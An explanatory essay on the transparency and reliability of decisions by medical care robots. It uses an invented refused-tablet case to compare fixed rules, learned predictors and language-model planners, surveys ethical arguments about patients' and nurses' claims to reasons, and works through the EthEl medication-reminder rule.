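# Transparency and reliability of decisions made by medical care robots

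## What care robots decide and what people ask about those decisions

A medical care robot is a machine with sensors and a body or face that helps to care for patients by reminding, monitoring, fetching, talking or calling staff. Some of this work involves decisions, meaning that software selects one of several actions without a person approving it first. Transparency is how far the people concerned can find out what a robot did, what information it used and how it chose. Reliability is how consistently the robot decides correctly under the conditions in which people use it. A robot can have either quality without the other, because a method nobody can follow may still produce good decisions and an easily understood rule may produce bad ones.

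The refused-tablet case is an invented example of where transparency and reliability matter in a care robot's decisions. At 16:00 the robot offers a hospital patient a tablet, and the patient refuses it. At 18:00 the robot calls a nurse.

The patient said no two hours ago and has heard nothing since, so they ask why a nurse is coming now. The nurse asks why the call came so late. If the patient falls ill that evening, an investigator asks what the robot sensed between four and six o'clock, for example whether the microphone picked up the refusal or a camera showed the tablet still in its cup. The hospital, which may own thirty of these robots, asks how often they get this wrong.

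The patient and the nurse want an explanation of why the robot made a particular decision, and they want it within a minute or so. The investigator may arrive weeks later and needs somebody to have kept a record. The hospital needs validation, which means testing, before and during use, whether a system is reliable enough for its purpose, and information about this one evening can't establish that.

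In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) put five written scenarios to 38 intensive-care nurses at two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses said they would act on a machine's recommendation only if they could check it at the bedside, question it, delay it or override it. They were particularly wary of robots giving medicine. One nurse asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision. This question concerns accountability, the duty of a person or organisation to justify a decision and bear the consequences. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is narrower. Most of these nurses rarely used AI at work, so their answers are good evidence of what nurses expect to need but weaker evidence of what would help them.

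People disagree about how to respond when a patient refuses medication, so a hospital that wants to count its robot's mistakes must first decide whether leaving the patient alone for two hours is one. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) gave each of 524 people, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, one of eight short stories in which a human or robot nurse faces such a refusal. Readers found it more acceptable for the nurse to respect the refusal than to reject it for the patient's own good, but they rated the nurse who respected it as less competent and less trustworthy.

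### What the robots of 2026 do

Many hospital robots only carry things and decide very little about care. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that HCA Florida JFK Hospital has brought in delivery robots for specimens, medications and equipment, and that NEURA Robotics launched a robot on 30 September that moves empty beds. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a 2022 review, describes an older delivery robot called TUG. Pharmacy staff summon it, type in the order of its stops and load the medicines, and nurses unload it at the other end. The robot finds its way along the corridors, while people choose the medicine, the patient and the time. This division may become less clear, as a German project called MuRoC is developing a ward logistics robot that can also interact with patients, according to idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026).

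Other robots talk, such as Furhat, a robotic head with an animated face projected onto the inside of a translucent mask. For a trial at Medisch Spectrum Twente, a hospital in the Dutch city of Enschede, researchers connected Furhat to GPT, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text), so that it could answer questions about osteoarthritis. *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication* (2026) describes the process. One service turns the patient's speech into text. The language model then looks for an answer on websites that the hospital's rheumatology department has approved. Another service turns the answer into speech, and the face moves its lips to match.

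Twenty volunteers first tried the robot in a laboratory and rated it slow and somewhat unpredictable. The researchers switched to a faster model and a wired connection, and had the robot say it was thinking while it waited for an answer. Then 21 patients and 7 health professionals talked to it at the hospital. On a questionnaire where a score above 1.5 counts as a good experience, the patients averaged 2.13 and the professionals 1.89, though professionals complained that it packed four or five pieces of advice into one sentence and mispronounced technical terms. The study had no comparison group, and the scores measure how much people liked using the robot. In the University of Twente's *Social robot with AI shows promise for patient and clinician acceptance*, lead researcher Jan-Willem van 't Klooster warned against taking the scores as evidence of better care.

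The Furhat robot gives patients information but does not decide whether anyone receives a treatment or a visit from a nurse. This is typical. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) found that care robots use language models mostly for conversation.

Alter-Ego comes closer to making a care decision. It is a two-wheeled humanoid robot, 1.2 metres tall, that the Maugeri hospital in Milan began testing in April 2026 with patients who have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement. The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), which developed it with the University of Pisa, describes two ways of running it. In one, a clinician with a visor and a joystick sees through the robot's cameras, speaks through it, moves its hands and makes every decision. In the other, the robot works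 wholly or partly by itself on routine jobs such as welcoming patients and asking them to rate their pain. The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) reported that an operator was still controlling it remotely in June and that it was due to work autonomously from July.

Most of the autonomous jobs in the trial plan are errands, reminders and messages, but Alter-Ego also listens for words such as "pain", "help" and "thirst" and alerts staff when necessary. This function is described in trial registration NCT07572838, which the website Syfrah reproduces. Although the plan calls it exploratory, the software makes a care decision when it separates a cry for help from ordinary talk, because the result determines whether a patient gets a nurse. The registration does not treat the robot as a medical device under EU law, on the ground that it performs no diagnosis or therapy. The robot does not handle medicines,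 and Rachele Piras, a neurologist at the hospital, told reporters that nobody had considered letting it give out pills.

Boxes that dispense medicine in people's homes already make decisions like the one in the refused-tablet case, though they look much less like robots. *Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services* (Melkas, Judl and colleagues, 2025) describes the "medicine robots" of Päijät-Häme, a region of southern Finland. A care worker fills the box for a week or two. The box offers each dose on schedule and triggers an alarm if the client does not take it. In 2022 the region had 257 clients with such a machine. By January 2026 it had 614, and the machines were offering nearly 48,000 doses a month, according to the regional care authority's own presentation, Päijät-Hämeen hyvinvointialue's *Etähoiva ja teknologiayksikkö* (2026).

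Similar devices are used in Iceland and Wales. North Iceland Healthcare Institution's *Medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value* (2026) reports that 75 dispensers hand out 186 sachets of medicine a day, and that adherence, or how well patients keep to their prescriptions, is over 99.5 per cent. If that is the share of sachets that patients take, then up to one sachet a day goes untaken across the service, and each of these is a small refused-tablet case. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital dispensing device pilot helps participants remain in their own homes* describes a Welsh pilot in which the alert about a missed dose can go to relatives or to the council's alarm centre. Four out of five people in the pilot used the device successfully.

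### The steps of one decision

A robot's decision passes through four steps: sensing, estimating the patient's state, choosing, and acting or speaking. Errors can enter at any of them.

In the refused-tablet case the robot has to sense something to begin with: a voice, a face, the weight of a tablet in a cup. A television may drown out the patient's "no". A sensor that registers only that the tablet has left the cup cannot distinguish a patient who swallowed it from one who put it in a pocket. (Staff in Päijät-Häme supervise more than 800 doses a month, which closes that gap for those doses.)

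The software estimates the patient's state from the readings. A refusal may mean that the patient dislikes the tablet, feels sick or has become confused, and a good nurse would respond differently to each. If the software wrongly classifies confusion as a preference, it will wait when it should call for help.

The robot then chooses whether to offer the tablet again, wait or call someone. This choice can be wrong even if every earlier step was right. A two-hour delay does no harm with a vitamin tablet but may do a good deal of harm with a medicine for Parkinson's disease, so a single waiting time for all medicines will be wrong for some.

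Finally, the robot's alert has to reach someone. In August 2019 Evondos, the maker of one of the Finnish dispensers, warned its customers about a fault in how the system alerts a list of people in turn (*Urgent Field Safety Notice*, 2019). If an administrator added someone with no e-mail address, the system sent a text message to the first person on the list but did not pass the alarm any further. A dispenser could therefore detect a missed dose and raise the alarm correctly, but if the first person missed the text, nobody else would learn that the patient had gone without medicine. Evondos filled in the missing addresses and scheduled a software correction for the end of September.

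All of these errors can look the same from the bedside, because in each case the nurse comes late. Suppose the robot in the refused-tablet case chose to call at 16:30, but the message was stuck on a server until 18:00. Even an accurate explanation of the robot's choice would then give the nurse no information about the delay.

### Rules, predictors and planners

How much anyone can find out about the choosing step depends on the method the robot uses. The simplest method is a set of fixed rules that a person has written in advance, such as "if the tablet is still in the cup 120 minutes after the offer, call the nurse." The Finnish dispensers use rules like this to raise an alarm when a client leaves a dose untaken, somebody tries to break into the box, the medicine container is empty, or the mains power fails and the battery is running down.

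A short rule like this is an interpretable model, a decision procedure simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The nurse can see why the call came at 18:00 and work out that it would have come at 17:00 if the rule had specified 60 minutes. The nurse can't tell from the rule why somebody chose 120 minutes, or whether that was wise.

A learned predictor replaces the hand-written condition with a calculation that a computer has fitted to past cases. The calculation turns the robot's readings into a number, such as the estimated probability *p* that the patient will soon need help, and the robot calls a nurse once *p* reaches an alarm threshold *t*. In an invented example, *t* is 0.30 and *p* is 0.12 at 16:00, 0.21 at 17:00 and 0.31 at 18:00, so the robot calls a nurse at 18:00. If *t* were 0.20, the robot would call an hour earlier, but over the year nurses would also make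 more trips to patients who needed nothing.

Gillie AI, the software platform that receives the Finnish dispensers' alarms, is a working example, although it is not a robot. It combines the alarms with home-care workers' notes and with measurements such as blood pressure, learns over two to three weeks what is normal for each client, and flags departures from it. If a client is already unwell during those weeks, the platform could presumably learn a misleading baseline. Päijät-Hämeen hyvinvointialue credits it with anticipating up to half of the emergency visits made by clients living at home. That figure does not measure how often alerts are wrong, because it leaves out the alerts that no emergency followed.

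People can read a predictor's inputs, score and threshold. Whether they can also follow how the inputs produce the score depends mostly on the predictor's size. A predictor that adds one point for a refusal and two for a fever, and triggers a call at three points, is as interpretable as a rule. Nobody can directly read the workings of a network of millions of learned numbers, so developers often supply a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. In the refused-tablet case, the explanation might be that the refusal and a raised pulse contributed most to the score of 0.31.

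A language model planner uses a large language model to choose what the robot does. Other software describes in words what the robot has heard and sensed, lists the actions available to it, and prompts the model to choose. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a set of tests for such planners, uses one file that describes a hospital room, with its equipment and patients, and another that lists the robot's skills. The harmless instructions in the tests each take roughly one to four of those skills to carry out. In the refused-tablet case, the text might include the patient's remark that she would rather have the tablet with her tea. The model picks "wait", and at 18:00, when the tea has not arrived, it picks "call nurse". Few people writing rules would have thought of the tea, and this flexibility is much of the appeal of language model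 planners.

People can read the input text, the list of skills and the skill that the model chose. They cannot read the calculation that produced the choice, because it runs through billions of learned numbers, and it may give a different result on a second run with the same text. The model can also write a fluent reason for its choice, which raises doubt about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what actually caused the decision. The tea may have been why the robot waited, or the model may just as well have written a plausible sentence about a choice that had another cause. Post hoc explanations of predictors raise the same doubt. It hardly arises with a fixed rule, because people can read the same rule that the machine runs.

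Real systems mix these methods. In Päijät-Häme, a fixed rule raises the alarm about a missed dose, and Gillie then ranks clients by how urgently they seem to need attention. A nurse there who asks why an alert came late might need an explanation of both the rule and the ranking.

### Four views of what matters most

People who agree about how care robots work still disagree about what a hospital should require before it lets one decide when to call a nurse. Some think whoever runs the robot owes patients and clinicians reasons that they can understand and dispute. Others want the robot to follow rules that people can read, so that nobody has to rely on an explanation written afterwards. A third group values tested performance more than explanations, because they think a patient gains more from a robot that calls at the right time than from one that explains its mistakes well. A fourth would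 start with records and a clear statement of who is responsible, because any machine will eventually fail and someone must then be able to find out what happened and who is accountable.

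## The view that patients and clinicians are owed reasons

People who think a hospital owes patients and staff reasons for a robot's decisions appeal to consent, professional duty and the need to contest errors. Most of their writing is about software that advises clinicians rather than about robots, and ethicists disagree about whether such software must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews 44 papers on the question. Seventeen supported a requirement and 27 rejected one, although 10 of the 27 held that the answer depends on the context.

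### Consent, professional duty and contestability

A patient cannot agree to or refuse something unless she understands what she is choosing. In *Robots and Transparency*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) apply to robots the conditions for consent that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out. The patient must have the capacity to decide and be free from coercion. She must also receive the relevant information in a form she can understand, have a chance to take it in, and actively give permission.

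In the refused-tablet case, consent depends on what the patient knows at 16:00, when she says no. She needs to know what missing the dose may do to her. French law already requires health professionals to tell patients the foreseeable consequences of a refusal, according to *Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence*. She also needs to know that the robot will start a two-hour timer and then call a nurse, because otherwise she may misunderstand her choice and think that her refusal settles the matter.

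*Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* (2025) argues that explainability is essential to every medical procedure, with or without AI, because every procedure involves consent. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, deny that consent requires explainability. They point out that patients consent to treatment for illnesses whose cause no doctor knows, and that consent requires an understanding of risks and benefits. A patient interviewed for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (2023) was blunter: "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers." This objection seems right about the robot's inner workings. The patient who refuses a tablet doesn't need to know how software turns sound into words, but she does need to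 know that it sometimes gets words wrong and what happens if it does.

According to the argument from professional duty, a nurse must be able to check an alert because he is accountable for how he responds to it. An alert that reads "bed 12, high priority" gives him nothing to check, but if it reads "refused Parkinson's tablet at 16:00, tablet still in cup", he can look in the cup and ask the patient. The intensive-care nurses in Istanbul wanted this kind of check before they would act on a machine's recommendation.

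Blackman and Veerapen think clinicians can do without explanations. They write that doctors already follow clinical guidelines, although about half of the recommendations in them rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Doctors weigh a guideline against everything else they know about the patient, and could treat the output of an unexplained program the same way. But Blackman and Veerapen also conclude that fairness and fundamental rights rule out unexplained systems that decide autonomously. This concession matters more for care robots than for the advisory software they discuss, because a robot can decide to wait without alerting anyone. Between 16:00 and 18:00 the robot did this, so the nurse had no advice to check.

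Contestability means being able to challenge a decision. Suppose the patient never refused the tablet, and the microphone picked up a "no" from the television. Her notes now describe a refusal, and she can dispute it only if she knows that a robot was involved and somebody tells her what it recorded. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) similarly argues that patients who know AI contributed to a scan finding are better placed to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors.

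*“Just” accuracy?* (2022) also argues, on grounds of fairness, that AI should be explainable when it helps allocate scarce medical resources, because a fair procedure needs public reasons and a way to revise decisions. A robot that calls a nurse for one patient and holds off for another is helping to allocate the nurse's time, which is scarce in the evening.

But someone challenging a decision may not need an explanation of the calculation. Ploug and Holm, two ethicists whose work Freyer and colleagues review, ask for enough information about a system's data, possible biases, performance and role in the decision process to let a patient contest the result. For the patient with the television, the decisive fact is that the robot logged a "no" at 16:00. She also needs someone with the authority to correct the entry, because a right to express a view, like the one in European data-protection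 law, does not oblige anyone to act on it.

### Whether the robot itself can owe an answer

If somebody owes the patient an answer, it might be the robot. Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, argues that care robots can be answerable, meaning that people can fairly demand an explanation from them, without being accountable, which in his usage means being a fit target for blame or sanctions. His framework has seven premises:

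1. An actor is answerable for an action and its outcome insofar as others are justified in demanding an explanation.
2. They are justified if the action or the outcome affects their interests.
3. They are also justified if they have other good reasons, such as maintaining trust in a care home.
4. The explanation they demand concerns the actor's own reasons.
5. Those reasons differ from an account of what caused the outcome.
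6. How much blame or praise the actor deserves depends on the moral quality of the explanation.
7. The explanation may clear the actor of blame.

Kropf offers these premises as a description of how people already ask for and give reasons, not as a proof. The dispute is over whether the "actor" can be a machine. In his example, a care-home resident called Carry entertains a group with stories that another resident, Tom, told her in confidence. Tom can plainly demand an explanation. The next day NAO, a small humanoid robot moderating the group, discloses Tom's secrets in much the same way. Tom's interests suffer just as much, and Kropf sees nothing in the premises about interests and good reasons that limits the demand to humans.

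He does not think the robot's lack of intentions excuses it from giving reasons either. If a robot bumps into a nurse and makes him spill a patient's hot coffee on her, the nurse did not intend the spill. The patient may still ask him what happened, and she learns from his answer that he was not to blame.

The premise about the actor's own reasons is harder for a robot to satisfy, because it has no convictions. Kropf replies that a robot selects actions by programmed priorities and learned patterns, which serve as its reasons and which it can report. In the refused-tablet case, "I waited because my instructions give patients two hours to change their minds" would count as an answer to the patient. Since Kropf separates reasons from causes, the answer would count even if it left out a technical fault that had delayed the nurse.

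Moral quality, in the sixth premise, means that the explanation must appeal to moral standards other people could accept and must be sincere. Kropf thinks robots can appeal to such standards because their designers build them in, but he concedes that robots cannot be sincere. At most, a robot's statements can reliably reflect the processes that guided its action. Because a robot cannot endorse its reasons or feel remorse, and a sanction would mean nothing to it, he concludes that it is answerable in a limited sense but not accountable.

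Kropf grants robots a minimal form of sincerity, close to faithfulness, but even this is in doubt for language model planners. His argument is therefore weakest for the robots that use them, which are also the robots that talk best.

Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, argue that robots cannot answer for their actions. They draw on the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson, who understood caring as a compassionate response to another person's suffering. They hold that answering for an action requires the ability to respond ethically to the person who suffers, and that robots cannot develop this ability, so responsibility stays with caregivers, designers and institutions.

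Andtfolk and Estman agree with Kropf that no one should blame the robot. They disagree with him about whether its explanation can count toward the answer the patient is owed. Andtfolk and Estman hold that a hospital that lets the robot explain itself has not yet answered the patient. Kropf counts the robot's statement as an answer but admits that it lacks sincerity, so he gives the hospital no good reason to offer only that statement. On either view, a member of staff should be available to answer the patient's question.

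### What different people need to know

The word "transparency" causes confusion. Felzmann and colleagues note that in computing, a transparent process runs without the user noticing it, while data-protection law uses the word for processing that people can see and understand. They also distinguish telling people in advance what a system will do from letting them trace afterwards what it did.

The purposes of transparency vary with the audience. Felzmann and colleagues, adapting a list from the researcher Adrian Weller, write that developers want to find faults, users want to understand and challenge a decision, and regulators want to audit it in detail. The organisation that deploys the system may want people to feel comfortable enough to keep using it, or may want to steer them towards some action. These aims can conflict. A hospital might want an explanation that persuades the patient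 to swallow the tablet, but under the argument from consent, the explanation should leave her free to refuse.

Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) found in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* that clinicians and regulators also want different information about a model. Their study involved software without a robot. The UK's medicines regulator held four workshops in which clinicians, regulators and data scientists examined three models that predicted heart-attack risk from synthetic patient records. The regulators wanted to know which factors drove each model across all patients and which groups it performed poorly for, and they showed little interest in why one patient got a particular result. The clinicians wanted explanations of individual cases, along with a short briefing beforehand on the medical considerations behind the model.

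The data scientists showed the clinicians charts of how much each factor had contributed to one patient's score. The data scientists thought the charts were simple, but the clinicians were unhappy with them and said the charts would take too long to interpret on a busy ward.

One chart also shows a weakness in the argument from professional duty. The model wrongly classed a low-risk patient as high-risk, with 97 per cent confidence. The chart gave medically sensible grounds for this, as the patient was over 75 and had a history of stroke, kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat. A clinician who checked only those grounds would have found nothing wrong. To catch an error like this, a nurse needs evidence that does not come from the machine, such as the tablet in the cup.

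Patients face further obstacles. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a spot on a lung scan an 87 per cent probability of cancer and marks the parts of the image that it weighted most. When the patient asks why the result points to cancer, the radiologist cannot say. Even if she had a good explanation, she might lack the time to give it, and the patient might not follow it, since between 22 and 58 per cent of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. More technical detail can make matters worse, because overloaded patients tend to give up and defer to the doctor.

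Ankolekar therefore wants hospitals to ask whether patients can use an explanation, not just whether they received one. She suggests that it cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. At 16:00 the robot might say: "I heard you say no to your tablet, but I sometimes mishear. You can still take it now. If you don't, I'll tell a nurse at six, or sooner if you want." This takes about ten seconds and doesn't mention how the software works. The hospital could check whether the explanation worked by asking the patient what will happen at six.

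*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds and includes a plain-language label, a question to check that the patient has understood, and the option of a review by humans alone. Staff can cover the more general points beforehand.

### What 298 caregivers said

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 people who reported experience in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched short videos of four kinds of robot in random order, rated them on seven-point scales and could answer open questions about ethics. The robots were a delivery robot called TUG, one that lifts patients into bed, one that measures vital signs, and a wearable frame that helps people walk.

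| Robot's task | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| Helping patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Monitoring vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Assisting with mobility | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

Participants liked all four robots, but people in Mexico and Chile were less likely to expect to use one, perhaps because of the cost. The monitoring robot, the closest of the four to the one in the refused-tablet case, scored about a third of a point below the mobility robot on a separate ethics scale. Most of the differences were small, and none of the participants had handled the robots.

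In their written answers, participants asked for clear guidance for patients and staff on how a robot works and what it is for. They wanted hospitals to assign responsibility before a robot arrives. One participant, imagining a robot delivering the wrong drugs, asked, "Who takes the blame?" Many thought caregivers should always make the decisions that affect a patient's health.

These answers support part of the view that hospitals owe people reasons. Participants mostly described guidance in the form of training and advance information, and Londoño and colleagues quote few who asked for a robot to explain a particular decision. However, the questions did not cover such explanations, and a video of a robot working normally gives viewers little to ask about.

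### Dementia, emergencies and human hunches

A patient with dementia may not understand what a robot will do if she refuses, or may forget it within minutes. One of the surveyed caregivers proposed asking a relative for consent instead, and many doubted that robots belong in psychiatric wards, where patients might not understand what the machine is. Felzmann and colleagues warn that methods of informing people may fail with vulnerable users even if they work for others, and that researchers had not yet gathered evidence on which methods do work for vulnerable users.

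Defenders of the view can reply that dementia weakens only the argument from consent. The nurse still has to check the alert, and arguably has a greater need to know the reasons for it, because the patient's refusal may itself be a sign of confusion. A relative can contest an error on the patient's behalf. Many people with dementia can also understand part of an explanation, and "a nurse is coming because you haven't had your tablet" may be enough to keep the nurse's arrival from frightening them. None of this makes up for consent that the patient cannot give, and a relative who agreed to the use of the robot has not agreed to each of its later decisions.

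In an emergency there may be no time for reasons. If the patient is unresponsive at 17:00, the robot should call at once, and a nurse who stopped to study a chart would do harm. Yet research that Felzmann and colleagues cite suggests that people most need to understand what a robot does in critical situations, and that explanations matter less when everything is running as usual. The hospital can meet both needs by giving the information in stages. Staff can learn beforehand when the robot calls, the alert can carry one line ("not responding, refused tablet at 16:00"), and the full account can come later, just as doctors already treat unconscious patients first and explain afterwards.

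Human clinicians often cannot explain their decisions either. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors rely on many treatments they know to work without knowing why, and that critics who demand more from software apply a double standard. Lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, is a common example. Defenders of the view that reasons are owed reply that a doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she chose it for this patient, and would reconsider if the patient differed greatly from the people in the trials. They also doubt that test results for software carry over to new places as reliably as drug trial results do. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a program that in training had outperformed eye specialists but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

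The reply about lithium works for the refused tablet, since the nurse can say why he came at six without knowing how the medicine acts on the brain. It does not cover an experienced nurse who looks in early because a patient "doesn't seem right" but cannot explain further. Colleagues accept his hunch partly because they know his record and can question him. His mistakes affect his own patients, whereas a badly chosen waiting time affects the patients of all thirty robots.

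Kropf thinks that a nurse who has harmed a patient and says only "I have no idea" will probably still face blame, but that one who adds that he did not mean to do it and is sorry may not. This suggests that sincere regret can partly make up for a missing reason. A robot cannot offer sincere regret, so the patient has to judge its answer by the reasons alone.

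## The view that a robot's decisions should follow rules people can read

A patient can judge a robot by its reasons only if those reasons produced the decision. Readable rules meet this condition because the robot follows them to reach its decision, so supporters of such rules want hospitals to use an interpretable model wherever a decision could seriously harm someone.

### Rudin's argument and the asthma rule

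The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her main argument is that post hoc explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision. Such an explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the one that made the decision. If the imitation were perfect, the hospital could use the simpler model alone. If the simpler model matches the original in only nine decisions out of ten, it gives a false account of the tenth, and the nurse can't tell which decision that is.

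Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be simple. She gives the example of a list of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs as well.

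Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, and weaker for images and sound. A care robot uses both kinds of data. It may need a large neural network to recognize that a patient said "no", but it could decide whether to call a nurse using a short table that lists the medicine, the time it was offered and whether the tablet is still in the cup. Her argument therefore applies best to the step where the robot chooses what to do.

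*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, gives the standard example of why readability matters, though it concerns software rather than a robot. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best. When it compared a patient who died with one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in 86 per cent of cases, against 77 per cent for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. Another program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

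In the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because of this pattern would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up the risk shown on a separate graph for each factor and for some pairs of factors. Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too, but doctors could see the asthma graph and remove it. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods.

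A predictor in a care robot could learn a similar pattern. If nurses always hurry to patients who refuse Parkinson's medicine, few of those patients will come to harm, and a predictor trained on their records may rank such refusals as unimportant. However, people who read a rule will notice a fault only if they know enough to find it odd. Most doctors would question the line about asthma, but a waiting time of 120 minutes would seem as plausible to them as one of 90.

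### How EthEl got its rule

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take medicine and decides when to report a refusal. EthEl follows a written ethical rule that a program derived from examples. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain how they obtained the rule for MedEthEx, an earlier advice program. They started from a dilemma in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and a health professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

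Each action gets a separate score for each of the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. Scores run from +2, when the action fully satisfies the duty, to −2, when it seriously violates it. For harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe, preventable harm. The scores for doing good measure changes in the patient's quality of life in the same way.

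For autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. Like consent, a fully autonomous decision requires understanding and freedom from outside pressure, but the patient must also be free enough of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. A score of −2 never occurs because nobody forces treatment on the patient in this dilemma.

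The potential harm and benefit are each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them. The table lists the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| Refusal | Accept | Try again | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, refused on long-held religious grounds | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
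| Medicine that would ease some symptoms of a virus, refused because of a false rumour | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, refused by a man who has convinced himself that he has no cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, refused by a patient resigned to being an outcast | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

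The program uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It first subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. For the chemotherapy patient, this gives 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The program swaps the two actions in each case to create four examples of wrong answers. It then starts with a rule under which every action counts as better than every other, and adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

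The result has four lines. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the first action's scores for harm, benefit and autonomy minus the second action's. The first action is better if at least one line is true:

1. *a* is at least 3.
2. *h* is at least −1, *b* at least −3 and *a* at least −1.
3. *h* is at least 1 and *a* at least −2.
4. *b* is at least 3 and *a* at least −2.

Under the rule, a health professional should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of much benefit. The rule also gave the answers the team considered right in the other 14 cases. This is a modest test because the standard came from one book on medical ethics and the team's own ethicist.

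### The refused tablet under EthEl's rule

The Andersons later put the rule into Nao, the small humanoid robot from Kropf's example about confidences. Their 2010 Scientific American article, *Robot Be Good*, describes how it works. The overseer, typically a doctor, enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the hours until that harm occurs, the greatest expected benefit, and the hours until the patient loses that benefit. The robot updates the scores as time passes. It brings the medicine and reminds the patient, and it e-mails the overseer once notifying them becomes better than waiting.

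Suppose the tablet in the refused-tablet case is for Parkinson's disease, and the doctor enters a maximum harm of 2 after four hours and no separate benefit. The calculation also needs two assumptions that are not the Andersons': harm grows linearly, and the robot acts only on whole levels. Harm then rises by half a level an hour. Calling the nurse replaces trying again, so it scores −1 for autonomy, and waiting scores +1.

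| Time | Harm level | Call | Wait | Difference | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Wait |
| 17:00 | 0 (0.5 rounded down) | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Wait |
| 18:00 | 1 | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | 2, 0, −2 | Call |

At 18:00 the difference for harm is 2 and the difference for autonomy is −2, so line 3 is true and the robot calls the nurse.

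For a medicine that only brings benefit, line 4 requires a difference of at least 3 before the robot calls. If the greatest benefit is 2 and the patient loses it over four hours, the difference is 2 at 18:00 and reaches 4 at 20:00, so the robot calls two hours later than it would for the Parkinson's tablet. If the greatest benefit is 1, as it might be for a vitamin tablet, the difference never exceeds 2, so the robot never calls.

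The nurse who asks why the call came so late can now get an exact answer. It came at 18:00 because the doctor entered four hours, and it would have come at 17:00 if the doctor had entered two. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, add that people can trace each line of such a rule back to the case that produced it. Line 3 came from the man who denied that he had cancer. A nurse might reasonably doubt that his refusal of chemotherapy has much to do with an afternoon tablet, but can see the comparison and object to it.

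The example is heavily simplified. The harm from missed doses rarely rises at a constant rate, and EthEl would normally remind the patient again before reporting her. Rounding also delays the call by an hour. Without it, the harm level of 0.5 at 17:00 would produce a difference of 1, and line 3 would trigger the call then.

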